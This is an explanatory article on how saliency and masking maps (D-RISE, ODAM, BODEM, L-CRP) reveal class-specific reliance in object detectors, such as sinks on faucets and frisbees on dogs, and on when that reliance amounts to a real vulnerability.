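# Using saliency explanations to find weaknesses of object detectors in particular object classes

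## Object detectors, explanation maps and the step from reliance to vulnerability

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image and draws a labelled box around each. Developers of automated cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and aerospace engineers are trying them for locating the runway as an aircraft approaches. Missing an object here can lead to injury, and a detector that does well on average may still do badly on one class of object.

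An explanation map, or saliency map, is a heat map of how much each part of an image contributed to one detection. Researchers have used these maps to look for weaknesses in particular classes. If the map for a car is hot only over the wheels, one may suspect that the detector would miss a car whose wheels are out of view. If the map for a bottle is hot over the table under it, one may suspect that the detector would miss a bottle lying in the grass. *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data* (Moradi, Yan and colleagues, 2023) goes further and presents its mapping method, BODEM, as a way to reveal the vulnerabilities of detectors. However, inferring a vulnerability from a hot region takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

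### What a detector outputs and how testers score it

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (the coordinates of two opposite corners), a class label such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors compute this score by multiplying the estimated probability that the box contains any object by the estimated probability of the class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, warn that the score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee. The detector's network can produce thousands of overlapping candidate boxes for a single image. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box in each group of heavily overlapping boxes and discards the others, and a confidence threshold then removes the remaining low-confidence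 boxes.

Testers judge a detector's box by comparing it with one that a person has drawn around the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the detection is correct under the common requirement of at least 0.5. An object can count as missed even when a box covers half of it. If the detector's box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33, and the tester would record two errors, a false detection for the misplaced box and a missed detection (a false negative) for the pedestrian.

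Counting these errors gives precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number per class. The tester ranks all detections of the class from most to least confident, calculates precision and recall at each point down the list, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Zouzou and colleagues describe a common shortcut, in which the tester finds the best precision reached at or above each of eleven recall levels from 0 to 1 and averages the eleven values. The mean of AP over all classes, called mAP, is the main figure reported for most detectors.

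A deployed detector runs at a single confidence threshold, whereas AP summarizes performance over all thresholds. Developers commonly pick the threshold that gives the best F1 score, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). F1 balances precision and recall, but it does not account for the very different consequences of a false alarm and a missed pedestrian. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) similarly criticizes scores that average over many thresholds for giving less weight to the range that matters for safety. In that evaluation, some detectors missed some foreground pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01.

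Averaging also hides individual failures. *LFA* (2026), which concerns monitors that warn of a detector's errors during automated driving, avoids mAP for this reason. It labels an image as an error whenever at least one real object has no box of the right class at an IoU of 0.5. Counting errors this way for each class, at the threshold in use, is more informative than AP for determining whether a detector is weak in one class.

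### Why pixels outside the box can matter

The bounding box shows where the detector places the object, but not which pixels the detector used. A convolutional network, the type behind many detectors, turns the image into layers of feature maps, in which every value depends on a small patch of the layer before it. After many layers, a single value depends on a wide area of the original image, called its receptive field. Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, first proposes regions and then crops each one out of a late feature map. The crop covers only the object's area, but its values already contain information from the surroundings. Detectors of the YOLO family work in one stage on the full feature map. Only the older R-CNN design, which crops each region out of the image itself before computing any features, keeps the context (everything outside the object's bounding box) almost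 entirely away from the classifier.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, built small networks on each of these three plans and tested them on artificial images divided into four quadrants. The top-left quadrant held the object, a pullover or a shirt, and the other three held either nothing or other items of clothing. They could control exactly how well the surroundings predicted the object by choosing those items. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

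| Surroundings of the object | Crop from the image | Crop from the feature map | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random items | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Items typical of the class 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Items always typical of the class | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Always typical in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

In the last two rows, the uncropped network's dependence on the surroundings gave it a perfect score, then a score of zero once the surroundings changed sides. No street or kitchen predicts its contents as perfectly as these quadrants did, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about detectors in use. The result does show that a tester cannot tell from a high test score whether the network learned the object or its neighbours.

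In photographs, detectors depend less on background, and the dependence varies more between classes. Kayhan and van Gemert took COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, blacked out everything outside an object's true box, and then gradually uncovered the background. Both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 did best with 100 pixels of background on each side, at 90.2% and 87% accuracy, and lost some accuracy as more was uncovered. With no background, Faster R-CNN lost 61% accuracy on bottles. YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books, but did slightly better on cats, beds and giraffes. When the object itself was blacked out instead, both detectors could still classify traffic lights, but accuracy on dogs and fire hydrants fell by more than 70%.

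A photograph with a black surround is unusual in itself, and some of the loss in these figures may come from that and not from the missing context. The tests also scored mainly the class label and applied a loose standard to the position of the box. But the black surround does not easily explain the differences between classes within one detector, since every class had the same treatment.

Context therefore often helps, and relying on it is not in itself a fault. A baseball glove in a photograph may be a small brown blob, and the player wearing it is good evidence of what the blob is. Reliance becomes a concern when the detector will encounter the object outside its usual context. Newer designs still depend on context. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) found this dependence in five detectors in *ContextShift*, including the recent YOLO26M and RF-DETR.

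### Two families of explanation map

Gradient methods compute a map from the inside of the network, so they need access to its features and weights. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, describe a method of this kind made for detectors. It takes one number that the detector has output for one box, say the class score, which we can write as Y. For each feature map A<sub>k</sub> it computes the gradient of Y, which gives, position by position, how strongly Y would respond to a small change in the feature there. It smooths the gradient a little, because raw gradients are noisy, multiplies it by the feature values position by position, adds up the results over all feature maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

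H = ReLU( Σ<sub>k</sub> Φ(∂Y/∂A<sub>k</sub>) ∘ A<sub>k</sub> )

H is the heat map, Φ is the smoothing, ∘ is multiplication position by position, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only regions that increased Y remain. Computing one map takes about two milliseconds. Because Y can be any output of the detector, the method can also explain the four sides of the box separately. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the heat for the class score is concentrated in the middle of the object, and the heat for the box sides is near its edges. They also found that different detectors gave different maps for the same person and the same dog, although all of them detected both with high confidence. A pattern in one trained detector's maps may therefore not carry over to another detector that scores equally well.

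Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, was developed for image classification, where a model gives one answer for the whole picture. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a single weight per map, which discards the spatial information needed to separate one object from its neighbour. Gwon and Howell, in *ODSmoothGrad*, illustrate the result with a photograph of two Labradors. The classifier's map shows one patch of heat for the class "Labrador", while a detector needs two maps, one for each dog it has boxed. In Zhao and Chan's test on COCO, the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the right object's box only 26.7% of the time, against 91.9% for ODAM. A detector also has to estimate the numbers that define each box and choose among many overlapping candidates. For this reason Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency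 Maps*, designed the masking method D-RISE for detectors instead of applying a classifier's method unchanged.

A map confined to its object helps tell objects apart, but it can hide context effects. Zhao and Chan also trained detectors so that each object's map would not highlight neighbouring objects. The maps became better at distinguishing people in a crowd, but did slightly worse in tests of whether the highlighted pixels drive the confidence score. Zhao and Chan point out this conflict, since a map that separates objects perfectly would have to leave context out.

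Masking methods need no access to the network's internals. They cover part of the image, run the detector again and record what changed. In the 2023 version of BODEM, Moradi and colleagues used local masks, which disturb pixels inside the object, and distant masks, which disturb pixels outside it. This is useful for testing the effects of the object and its surroundings separately. Their 2024 revision instead covers the image with random groups of square blocks, starting at 128 × 128 pixels and halving the width and height at each level until the blocks are 4 × 4.

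BODEM in this later form uses nothing but box coordinates. For each masked image it finds the box nearest to the original one and gives every covered block an importance of

1 − IoU(original box, new box),

then averages over all the masks that covered the block. If a mask pushes the pedestrian's box from the earlier example 10 pixels sideways, the IoU is 0.6 and the covered blocks score 0.4. The simplicity has a price. A mask that cuts the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.55 but leaves the box in place scores zero, although the detection is now close to a threshold of 0.5. (Moradi and colleagues note that one can add confidence scores to the measure where the detector supplies them.) And a block with zero importance at a coarse level stays at zero at every finer one, so the method cannot recover a small region that the coarse masks overlooked.

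The two families also differ in what they can prove. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change in the features, without any change to the image itself. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says that gradient and activation methods solve the problem of speed, but that testing what a model relies on requires changing the input. Masking does this but requires many runs of the detector; D-RISE with 5,000 masks took about three minutes for an image in Zhao and Chan's comparison. Neither family identifies which property of a region matters to the detector, an objection that *PIEDet* (2026) makes to all maps produced by a separate procedure after the prediction. If a map highlights a wheel, the detector could be using its roundness, its spokes or the dark gap beneath the frame, and these would call for different repairs.

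### From reliance to vulnerability

A detector has a reliance on a region if its output depends on that region, as a map or a deliberate change to the image can show. It has a vulnerability if some change that can plausibly occur, or that someone could plausibly make, leaves the object recognisable to a person and still makes the detector fail. The argument from one to the other runs in four steps:

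1. The map shows reliance in one image.
2. The pattern holds across the class.
3. Changing the region makes the detector fail.
4. The change can occur in use.

A detector on a car's rear camera, for example, should find bicycles behind the car. In one photograph, the saliency map for a detected bicycle highlights the front wheel, which suggests that the detector relied on the wheel. This can be wrong, because maps contain noise and some methods highlight regions that did not affect the detection. If covering the wheel changes neither the bounding box nor the confidence score, the detector did not rely on it.

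Even if the detector does rely on the front wheel in that photograph, it may not do so in others. Perhaps a hedge hid most of the bicycle and left little but the front wheel visible, while in pictures of whole bicycles the heat spreads over the frame and handlebars. Testers can check this with a class-average map, for which they crop, align and average the maps of all detections of the class. But an average can mislead by showing a pattern that no single detection has. For example, if half the maps are hot on the front wheel and half on the rear one, the average shows moderate heat on both.

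Suppose the maps for many photographs all show that the wheels contribute most to detecting a bicycle. A tester covers both wheels, and the confidence drops from 0.92 to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the bicycle, because the frame and saddle are enough. The maps were right about which region contributed most, but they could not show whether the detector would find the bicycle without it.

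Finally, the detector may miss a bicycle when black rectangles cover its wheels. Such rectangles do not appear on real bicycles behind a car, and they add hard edges and a flat colour that were rare in the training images. A low wall or a pair of full pannier bags may therefore hide the same wheels without causing a miss. If the bags do cause a miss, and any driver who turned round would see a bicycle, the tester has found a vulnerability.

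BODEM's most interesting class finding suggests reliance but does not establish that it is a vulnerability. Moradi and colleagues applied the 2024 version to a YOLOv5 detector that finds buttons, menus and other controls in screenshots for automated software testing. From many explanation maps, they concluded that the detection of small controls such as checkboxes depends heavily on the neighbouring areas, and that disturbing small parts of those areas can mislead the detector. On ordinary screenshots, the detector found 94% of the unchecked boxes and 89% of the checked ones, so its test scores did little to reveal this dependence. Moradi and colleagues do not report how often the pattern appeared, and they disturbed the images with masks. Running the detector on realistically redesigned screens, with a different label or icon beside a checkbox, would show whether this reliance is also a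 vulnerability.

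## What masking tests show about detectors of everyday objects

In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues used their masking method, D-RISE, to make saliency maps for all 80 COCO object classes with two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. For some classes, detection seemed to depend on a small part of the object or on something beside it. Sinks are the clearest example, because the maps highlighted the faucet, which lies outside the sink's bounding box.

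### How D-RISE computes a map

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers random parts of an image thousands of times and measures how closely the detector's new boxes match the original detection each time. Parts of the image score higher if they were visible when the match was close. The method adapts RISE, an earlier method for image classifiers, which scores the visible parts by the probability of the class.

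The tester starts by writing the detection of interest, the target, as a list of numbers:

d<sub>t</sub> = [L<sub>t</sub>, O<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>]

L holds the corners of the box. O is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class. P holds one probability for each class. The target has an objectness of 1, a probability of 1 for its own class, and a probability of 0 for every other class.

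Each mask begins as a coarse grid, usually of 16 × 16 cells, in which every cell independently has a 50% chance of staying visible. The program enlarges this grid to slightly more than the size of the image, softens the borders between cells, and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset, so the borders fall in different places from mask to mask. With a 16 × 16 grid, one cell covers 40 × 30 pixels of a 640 × 480 photograph.

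The detector then runs on every masked image and returns its proposals, the candidate boxes before any filtering. D-RISE compares each proposal d<sub>j</sub> with the target:

s(d<sub>t</sub>, d<sub>j</sub>) = IoU(L<sub>t</sub>, L<sub>j</sub>) × (P<sub>t</sub> · P<sub>j</sub>) / (‖P<sub>t</sub>‖ ‖P<sub>j</sub>‖) × O<sub>j</sub>

The middle factor is the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities. It is 1 if all of the proposal's probability is on the target's class and 0 if none is. Faster R-CNN outputs no objectness score, so the last factor is left out for that detector. Because the score multiplies the factors, one low factor is enough to make it low.

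A masked image i receives the score of its best-matching proposal as its weight, and the map H is the weighted sum of all N masks:

w<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j</sub> s(d<sub>t</sub>, d<sub>j</sub>)

H = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> M<sub>i</sub>

Here M<sub>i</sub> is the mask, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a covered one. The maximum is necessary because a detector has no fixed output for a particular object. When a mask covers half of a sink, a different proposal may fit the sink best.

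Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps. Processing each image on an Nvidia Tesla V100 GPU took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same masked images are used for every detection in the photograph, so mapping ten objects takes no more detector runs than mapping one.

A finer grid of 30 × 30 cells can show smaller details, but it leaves more speckles unless the tester also adds masks. More cells do not by themselves make a map more accurate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested RISE on four image classifiers by deleting the highlighted pixels first and measuring how fast the classifier's score fell. Going from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 cells made the result worse for all four, and at 32 × 32 only one did clearly better than at 8 × 8. The test did not vary the number of masks, so the finer grids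 may have needed more of them.

The cosine factor can miss a general loss of certainty, because it depends only on the proportions between the class probabilities. Suppose a proposal has a probability of 0.4 for "sink", 0.3 for "toilet" and 0 for the rest. The length of this list is 0.5, and the cosine similarity with the target is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a mask halves both probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.15, the similarity is still 0.8. With YOLOv3, the loss of certainty can still lower the objectness score. Faster R-CNN has no objectness factor, so the loss would go unrecorded unless the list of classes includes "background".

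### A sink, a faucet and a wall

An invented example with three cells shows how a region outside the box becomes hot. The cells contain a faucet (F), a basin (B) and a piece of wall (W), and the sink's box encloses only the basin. Each of three masks covers a different cell and leaves the other two visible. For simplicity, the example omits the objectness factor.

| Visible cells | IoU with the original box | Class similarity | Weight of the mask |
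|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet and basin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Basin and wall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Faucet and wall | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Each cell collects the weights of the masks that left it visible:

F = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84

B = 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02

W = 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42

The faucet ranks close behind the basin although it is outside the box. The wall scores 0.42 although it contributed little to the detection, because it was visible in two masks where part of the detection score remained. A region that contributes nothing does not score zero, so only the differences between cells are informative.

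The second row of the table, where only the faucet is covered, does not settle whether the detector still finds the sink. The IoU of 0.6 would pass the usual requirement of 0.5, but the class similarity of 0.5 is ambiguous. It could come from probabilities of 0.3 for "sink" and 0.52 for "toilet", in which case the detector has mislabelled the sink. It could also come from 0.1 for "sink" and 0.05 for each of twelve other classes, in which case "sink" is still the most probable label, though with very low confidence. D-RISE adds all of this into one number per cell, so a tester who wants to know about failures should keep the outputs for the individual masks and check them against the threshold in use.

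### Class-average maps

To make an average map for each class, Petsiuk and colleagues cropped each detection's map to the box and some of its surroundings, and rescaled the crops so that all the boxes had the average size for the class. They then normalized the maps and averaged them pixel by pixel. The average box is in the middle of the resulting map, with a margin of context around it.

For YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues used 40,000 photographs and 5,000 masks of 30 × 30 cells. At 70 seconds per photograph, this comes to about 32 days on a single V100. Faster R-CNN is slower, so they used only 5,000 photographs and 2,000 masks for it, as they explain in their supplement. The two sets of averages are not a strict comparison of detectors because the Faster R-CNN maps come from fewer photographs. Each of those maps is also probably noisier, since it combines a fine grid with few masks.

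The best-known findings come partly from these averages and partly from single photographs, which deserve less weight.

| Class | Where the importance was high | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | Above the box, at the faucet | Single map and class average |
| Skis | On the ski poles, outside the box | Single map |
| Laptop | On the Apple logo | Single map |
| Cat | On the face more than the body | Single map |
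| Person | On the upper body | Class average |
| Giraffe | Spread over the whole body | Class average |

The laptop map is the easiest to overinterpret. A detector that needed the Apple logo would miss every other make of laptop, and an ordinary test on varied photographs would expose that failure. The logo is probably one of several cues, and probably dominated in this photograph because it was large and clear. The map suggests that the logo helped here, but gives no reason to expect that the detector would miss the laptop if a sticker covered the logo.

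Reliance on a cat's face is a more plausible weakness, since cats often turn away from the camera or sleep with their heads tucked in. The detector could still recognize those cats from their bodies. D-RISE doesn't test this directly, because its masks hide random pieces of the body as well as hiding the face half of the time, while a cat seen from behind may have its whole body in view. The average saliency map for people raises a similar question about those whose upper bodies are out of view, and other researchers have tested detectors on hidden people directly.

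The giraffe average shows importance spread evenly over two overlapping bodies, one facing left and one facing right, because it merges two groups of photographs. The even spread makes sense for an animal with a pattern all over its skin. It also agrees with the covering tests by Kayhan and van Gemert, in which YOLOv3 did slightly better on giraffes once the background was removed. Results from two different procedures therefore suggest that the detector relies mainly on the animal itself for this class.

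### Maps of missed and confused objects

D-RISE can also produce a saliency map for an object that the detector missed. The tester uses the true box and label from the human annotations as the target. The masking and scoring stay the same, since the target does not have to be one of the detector's own detections. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods cannot do this, because without a detection there is no output to start the backward calculation from.

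In their example, the detector missed a backpack, but the saliency map was hot on the straps. They interpret this as a sign that the detector uses straps as evidence for backpacks and that the failure probably happened in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A map without a distinct hot region would instead suggest that the detector never learned the necessary features.

This diagnosis is reasonable, but the heat map supports it less strongly than it seems to, because the map shows only relative importance and always has a hottest region after rescaling for display. The straps could appear bright red even if the best proposals matched the missing backpack with scores between 0.01 and 0.03. The tester can check the diagnosis by printing the proposals for the unmasked photograph. A well-placed "backpack" box with a confidence of 0.45 would mean that a threshold of 0.5 removed it.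 A confident box that was discarded for an overlapping one would confirm the suspicion about non-maximum suppression. If neither box exists, the detector had only faint evidence of the backpack, and the later steps did not cause the miss.

When a detector mistakes one object for another, the tester makes one saliency map for the true label and one for the detector's answer, then subtracts one from the other. In one photograph, the detector labelled a television as a microwave. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* attributes this error to the television's surroundings in the text, but to its control panel, which resembles a microwave's, in the caption. Developers would need photographs of televisions in kitchens to correct the first problem, and more televisions with such panels to correct the second. The map can show where the evidence was, but choosing between the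 explanations would require editing the photograph to replace either the panel or the kitchen.

Mapping methods also disagree about errors of this kind. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a horse that a detector labelled as a bird. The paper's own method, which scores groups of patches together, highlighted the horse's body and a tree outside the box. The other methods compared did not highlight the tree. The tree is a plausible cause because birds and trees appear together in photographs, but a plausible explanation can lead people to accept a wrong map. Removing the tree and running the detector again would give much better evidence.

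Later researchers made the analysis of failures more systematic. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, argue that random masks leave noise in the map, and they replace them with a search. They divide the image into 100 small regions of similar colour and add regions to a set S one at a time, each time choosing the region that raises this score the most:

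F(S) = best match when only S is visible + (1 − best match when S is covered)

A match is the IoU with the true box multiplied by the confidence for the true class. A region therefore ranks high if it can support the detection by itself and if the detection weakens when the region is removed from the image. The search tries 100 regions in the first step, 99 in the second and so on, for a total of 5,050 trials. With two detector runs per trial, the full search takes 10,100 runs, about twice as many as D-RISE with 5,000 masks. *PhaseWin* (2026) presents a faster search that used an average of 477 runs on misclassified COCO objects, with 50 regions instead of 100.

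Chen and colleagues applied their search to Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text. They sampled three misclassified and three undetected objects from every COCO class, which is enough to compare mapping methods but too few to diagnose a class. They also measured how often using a map to choose which regions of the photograph to hide led the detector to get the object right. This is more informative than a heat map alone, because if a detector misclassifies an object in the whole photograph but labels it correctly once some regions are hidden, something in those regions contributed to the error.

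Such views are fairly common. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) lists a success rate of 34.59% for D-HSIC, an older masking method, on misclassified COCO objects. Objects that the detector missed entirely are harder to explain. On COCO, the best match in *PhaseWin* averaged only about 0.22 as the search uncovered the image from the most to the least important region. Maps of missed objects are therefore often based on weak responses, and the backpack straps may be an example.

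### What an average can hide

Averaging by position works well for sinks because a faucet is nearly always above the basin. It works badly when the position of the nearby object varies. A dog may be to the left of a frisbee, to the right of it or below it, so its importance would spread thinly over the whole margin of the average map. An empty margin therefore does not prove that the detector ignores the surroundings.

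Averaging also hides rare patterns. If a detector relies on a watermark that appears in 3% of the photographs of a class, the other 97% will obscure it. An alternative is to group similar maps before averaging them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had done this with an image classifier and discovered that it relied on a watermark. Petsiuk and colleagues tried the same on COCO and found no such anomaly, only mirror images of one another in separate groups. This is mildly reassuring, but *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) notes that the grouping method depends on the relevant feature being in a consistent position. The method could therefore miss a watermark that appears in different corners.

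One remedy is to add up importance by what a region contains instead of where it is. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named segments and tabulates the importance of each kind of segment over many images. On image classifiers, this revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the photographs and at varying positions. For frisbees, such a table could have a row for the importance of dogs, wherever they appear in the images. The method needs a program that names segments reliably, and the table would still miss cues without a name, such as a certain kind of lighting.

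An object's size may also produce a pattern that looks like a property of its class. Small objects can look dependent on context for reasons that have little to do with their class. Petsiuk and colleagues divided the snowboards into the smallest 30%, the middle 40% and the largest 30%, and printed an average map for each group, which is the right kind of check for this effect.

One cause of heat outside the box is the size of the mask's cells. In a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, a cell of the finer grid covers about 21 × 16 pixels. If the snowboard is only 20 pixels long, most masks that cover it also cover some snow around it, so heat spreads to the snow even if the detector uses only the board. Rescaling the small crops to the average size enlarges the area of heat outside the box.

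Networks can also rely more on context when an object is small. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studied image retrieval, in which a program looks for pictures of the same object, and compared the accuracy of ten networks with and without the background. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, kept only 66% of its accuracy when it had the object's pixels alone. The proposed explanation is the wide receptive field of the deep layers, and the effect was larger for smaller objects. If this carries over to detectors, a class that usually appears small will show more reliance on context than a class that usually fills the frame. A fair comparison between frisbees and beds would therefore use objects of the same size in the image.

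Whether a region counts as "outside the box" depends on how people drew the boxes. The COCO annotators did not count the faucet as part of the sink, and Petsiuk and colleagues realized this only after seeing the importance above the sinks. If the annotators had included it, the same detector behaviour would have looked like ordinary reliance on a part of the object. The label convention determines whether the result is reported as a context bias, but it does not change whether the detector finds a sink without a faucet.

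Besides the doubts about what the detectors relied on, Petsiuk and colleagues did not show that relying on faucets makes a detector vulnerable, because they never removed the faucets. They could have painted tiles over the faucets in a few hundred photographs and counted the missed sinks, with an equal area of plain wall repainted in a control group. Some real sinks also have no faucet beside the basin, because their taps are mounted high on the wall or they stand in a showroom without fittings. Without that count, the sink finding is good evidence that two detectors relied on faucets, but little evidence of how often they fail.

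### Taking the dog away from the frisbee

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) did carry out a removal test, on a different detector and class, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They object that an ordinary heat map often just resembles the bounding box and so adds little. Their method, L-CRP, makes a separate map for each internal feature of the network, such as a feature that responds to dogs.

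The method is a backward calculation. It begins with the class score of one detection and distributes it over the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each neuron contributed:

R<sub>i←j</sub> = (z<sub>ij</sub> / z<sub>j</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>

R<sub>j</sub> is the share of the score assigned to neuron j, z<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z<sub>j</sub> is the sum of all contributions to j. If neuron i supplied a quarter of the input to j, it receives a quarter of j's share. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heat map. L-CRP isolates one feature by passing the score only through the channel (feature map) that encodes it.

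Dreyer and colleagues then calculate a context score for each feature, the share of its positive heat that falls outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. A score of 0 means the detector uses the feature only on the object, and 1 means only on the background. The score depends on the class. In YOLOv6, one feature responded to a wavy texture found in the blankets of beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for beds and birds, but part of the context for boats.

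To check these scores, they disturbed the backgrounds with noise, grey and random colours and measured how much the importance of each feature changed. The context scores correlated with this sensitivity at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. This agreement is good, but it concerns features inside the network and does not establish how many objects the detector would miss when the background is disturbed.

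They used the scores to identify frisbees as a class that YOLOv6 detected by relying on features of dogs. When they removed the dog from a photograph of a frisbee and a dog and filled the gap with artificial background, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. A frisbee without a dog is an ordinary sight, and a person would recognize it at once. This one photograph therefore comes close to showing a vulnerability, but the artificial filling may itself have disturbed the detector.

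The effect was smaller in their wider test, where they switched off the network's dog features for many photographs. The raw score for "frisbee" fell by about 6% when a dog was present and hardly changed when there was none. If a raw score of 2.0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88, a 6% fall to 1.88 gives 0.87. Most frisbees would still be detected after such a drop, and mainly those already close to the threshold would be at risk. Removing the companion can therefore matter, as the missed frisbee shows, but the average suggests that it usually matters little.

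The surfboard results suggest first testing classes that nearly always appear with another class. Switching off features of people affected the detection of surfboards more than switching off surfboard features affected the detection of people. In the training photographs, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. When two objects nearly always appear together, training does little to make a network learn the rarer one separately. In some photographs, switching off just three background features made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. These misses show that the detector relies strongly on the background, but switching off features inside a network is an artificial change, so the natural next test would be a photograph of a surfboard lying alone on the sand.

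The comparison also explains why class-average maps miss some context effects. YOLOv6 had features for detecting people that responded to kites, horses, beaches and splashing water, none of which has a fixed place relative to a person. In the average map of the "person" class for YOLOv3, importance was highest on the upper body. YOLOv3 is a different detector, but an average by position would be unlikely to show the kites even for YOLOv6.

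### More recent detectors

YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are now old, so their class maps are best treated as historical results. *Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists YOLOv12, the newly released YOLOv26 and RT-DETRv2 among the current real-time detectors. Several of the newer designs use transformers, which let each part of the image directly influence distant parts. Li and colleagues consider background information a significant help and designed their own detector, Association DETR, to use more of it. Reliance on context may not fade as detectors improve, since some developers are deliberately building it in.

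No one appears to have published class-average maps for the leading detectors of 2025 and 2026. The recent work on maps concerns single detections. *EIVE* (2026), for example, derives a map for each object from attention values that a transformer detector already computes, and tests the maps on COCO and street scenes. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports how often detections depend on pixels outside the box, but by detector and confidence level, not by class. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Zhao and Chan reported two milliseconds per map for their gradient method. At that speed, 100,000 maps would take less than four minutes, not counting the detector's own running time.

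There is evidence of another kind that newer detectors still do worse when the usual companions are absent. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical each pair of COCO classes is with normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose that 2% of images contain a toaster, 5% a microwave and 1% both. By chance, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of images would contain both, so the pair occurs ten times as often as expected. The NPMI is log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. Independent classes score 0, and classes that appear together less often than expected by chance score below 0.

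For each class, they selected some test photographs in which all the other objects were typical for that class and some in which they were all atypical. Co-DINO, a strong transformer detector, scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the photographs with atypical objects, the smallest gap among the five kinds of model they tested. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not consistently reduce it.

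The two groups contain different photographs, so some of the gap could have other causes. A skateboard beside a cat may be smaller or more hidden than one under a person. To address this, Gairola and colleagues used 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the companions. They also pasted objects into training images together with unusual companions, which narrowed the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and 23.0 on the artificial scenes. The small gain on real photographs suggests either that the pasted images were a weak remedy or that unusual companions explain only part of the gap. The 5.4 points are an average over classes, so they don't show whether sinks, frisbees or surfboards are still among the weak ones.

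The most safety-relevant finding about particular classes in a newer detector did not come from a saliency map. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools to generate and edit pictures and had it investigate a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving. The program proposes a feature the detector may rely on, generates pictures with and without it, and compares the scores. If the difference is too small, it revises its proposal and tries again, up to ten times. It concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and gives higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

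This procedure improves on a class average because it changes a named property and can find companions that have no fixed position. However, it can miss features that a model relies on. Li and colleagues built ten artificial models that each depended on two features. When a model needed both features, the program identified both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. Similarly, if a detector can recognize a pedestrian by either the crosswalk or the legs, a report that it "relies on crosswalks" may omit that the legs alone are enough.

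The pictures were also artificial, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that the detector would miss the pedestrian. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this reliance would be a serious vulnerability if it caused misses. Testing this would require photographs of people crossing with and without road markings, matched for distance and lighting, and a count of the misses at the car's detection threshold.

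## Checking the maps against known answers: a planted marker and randomised weights

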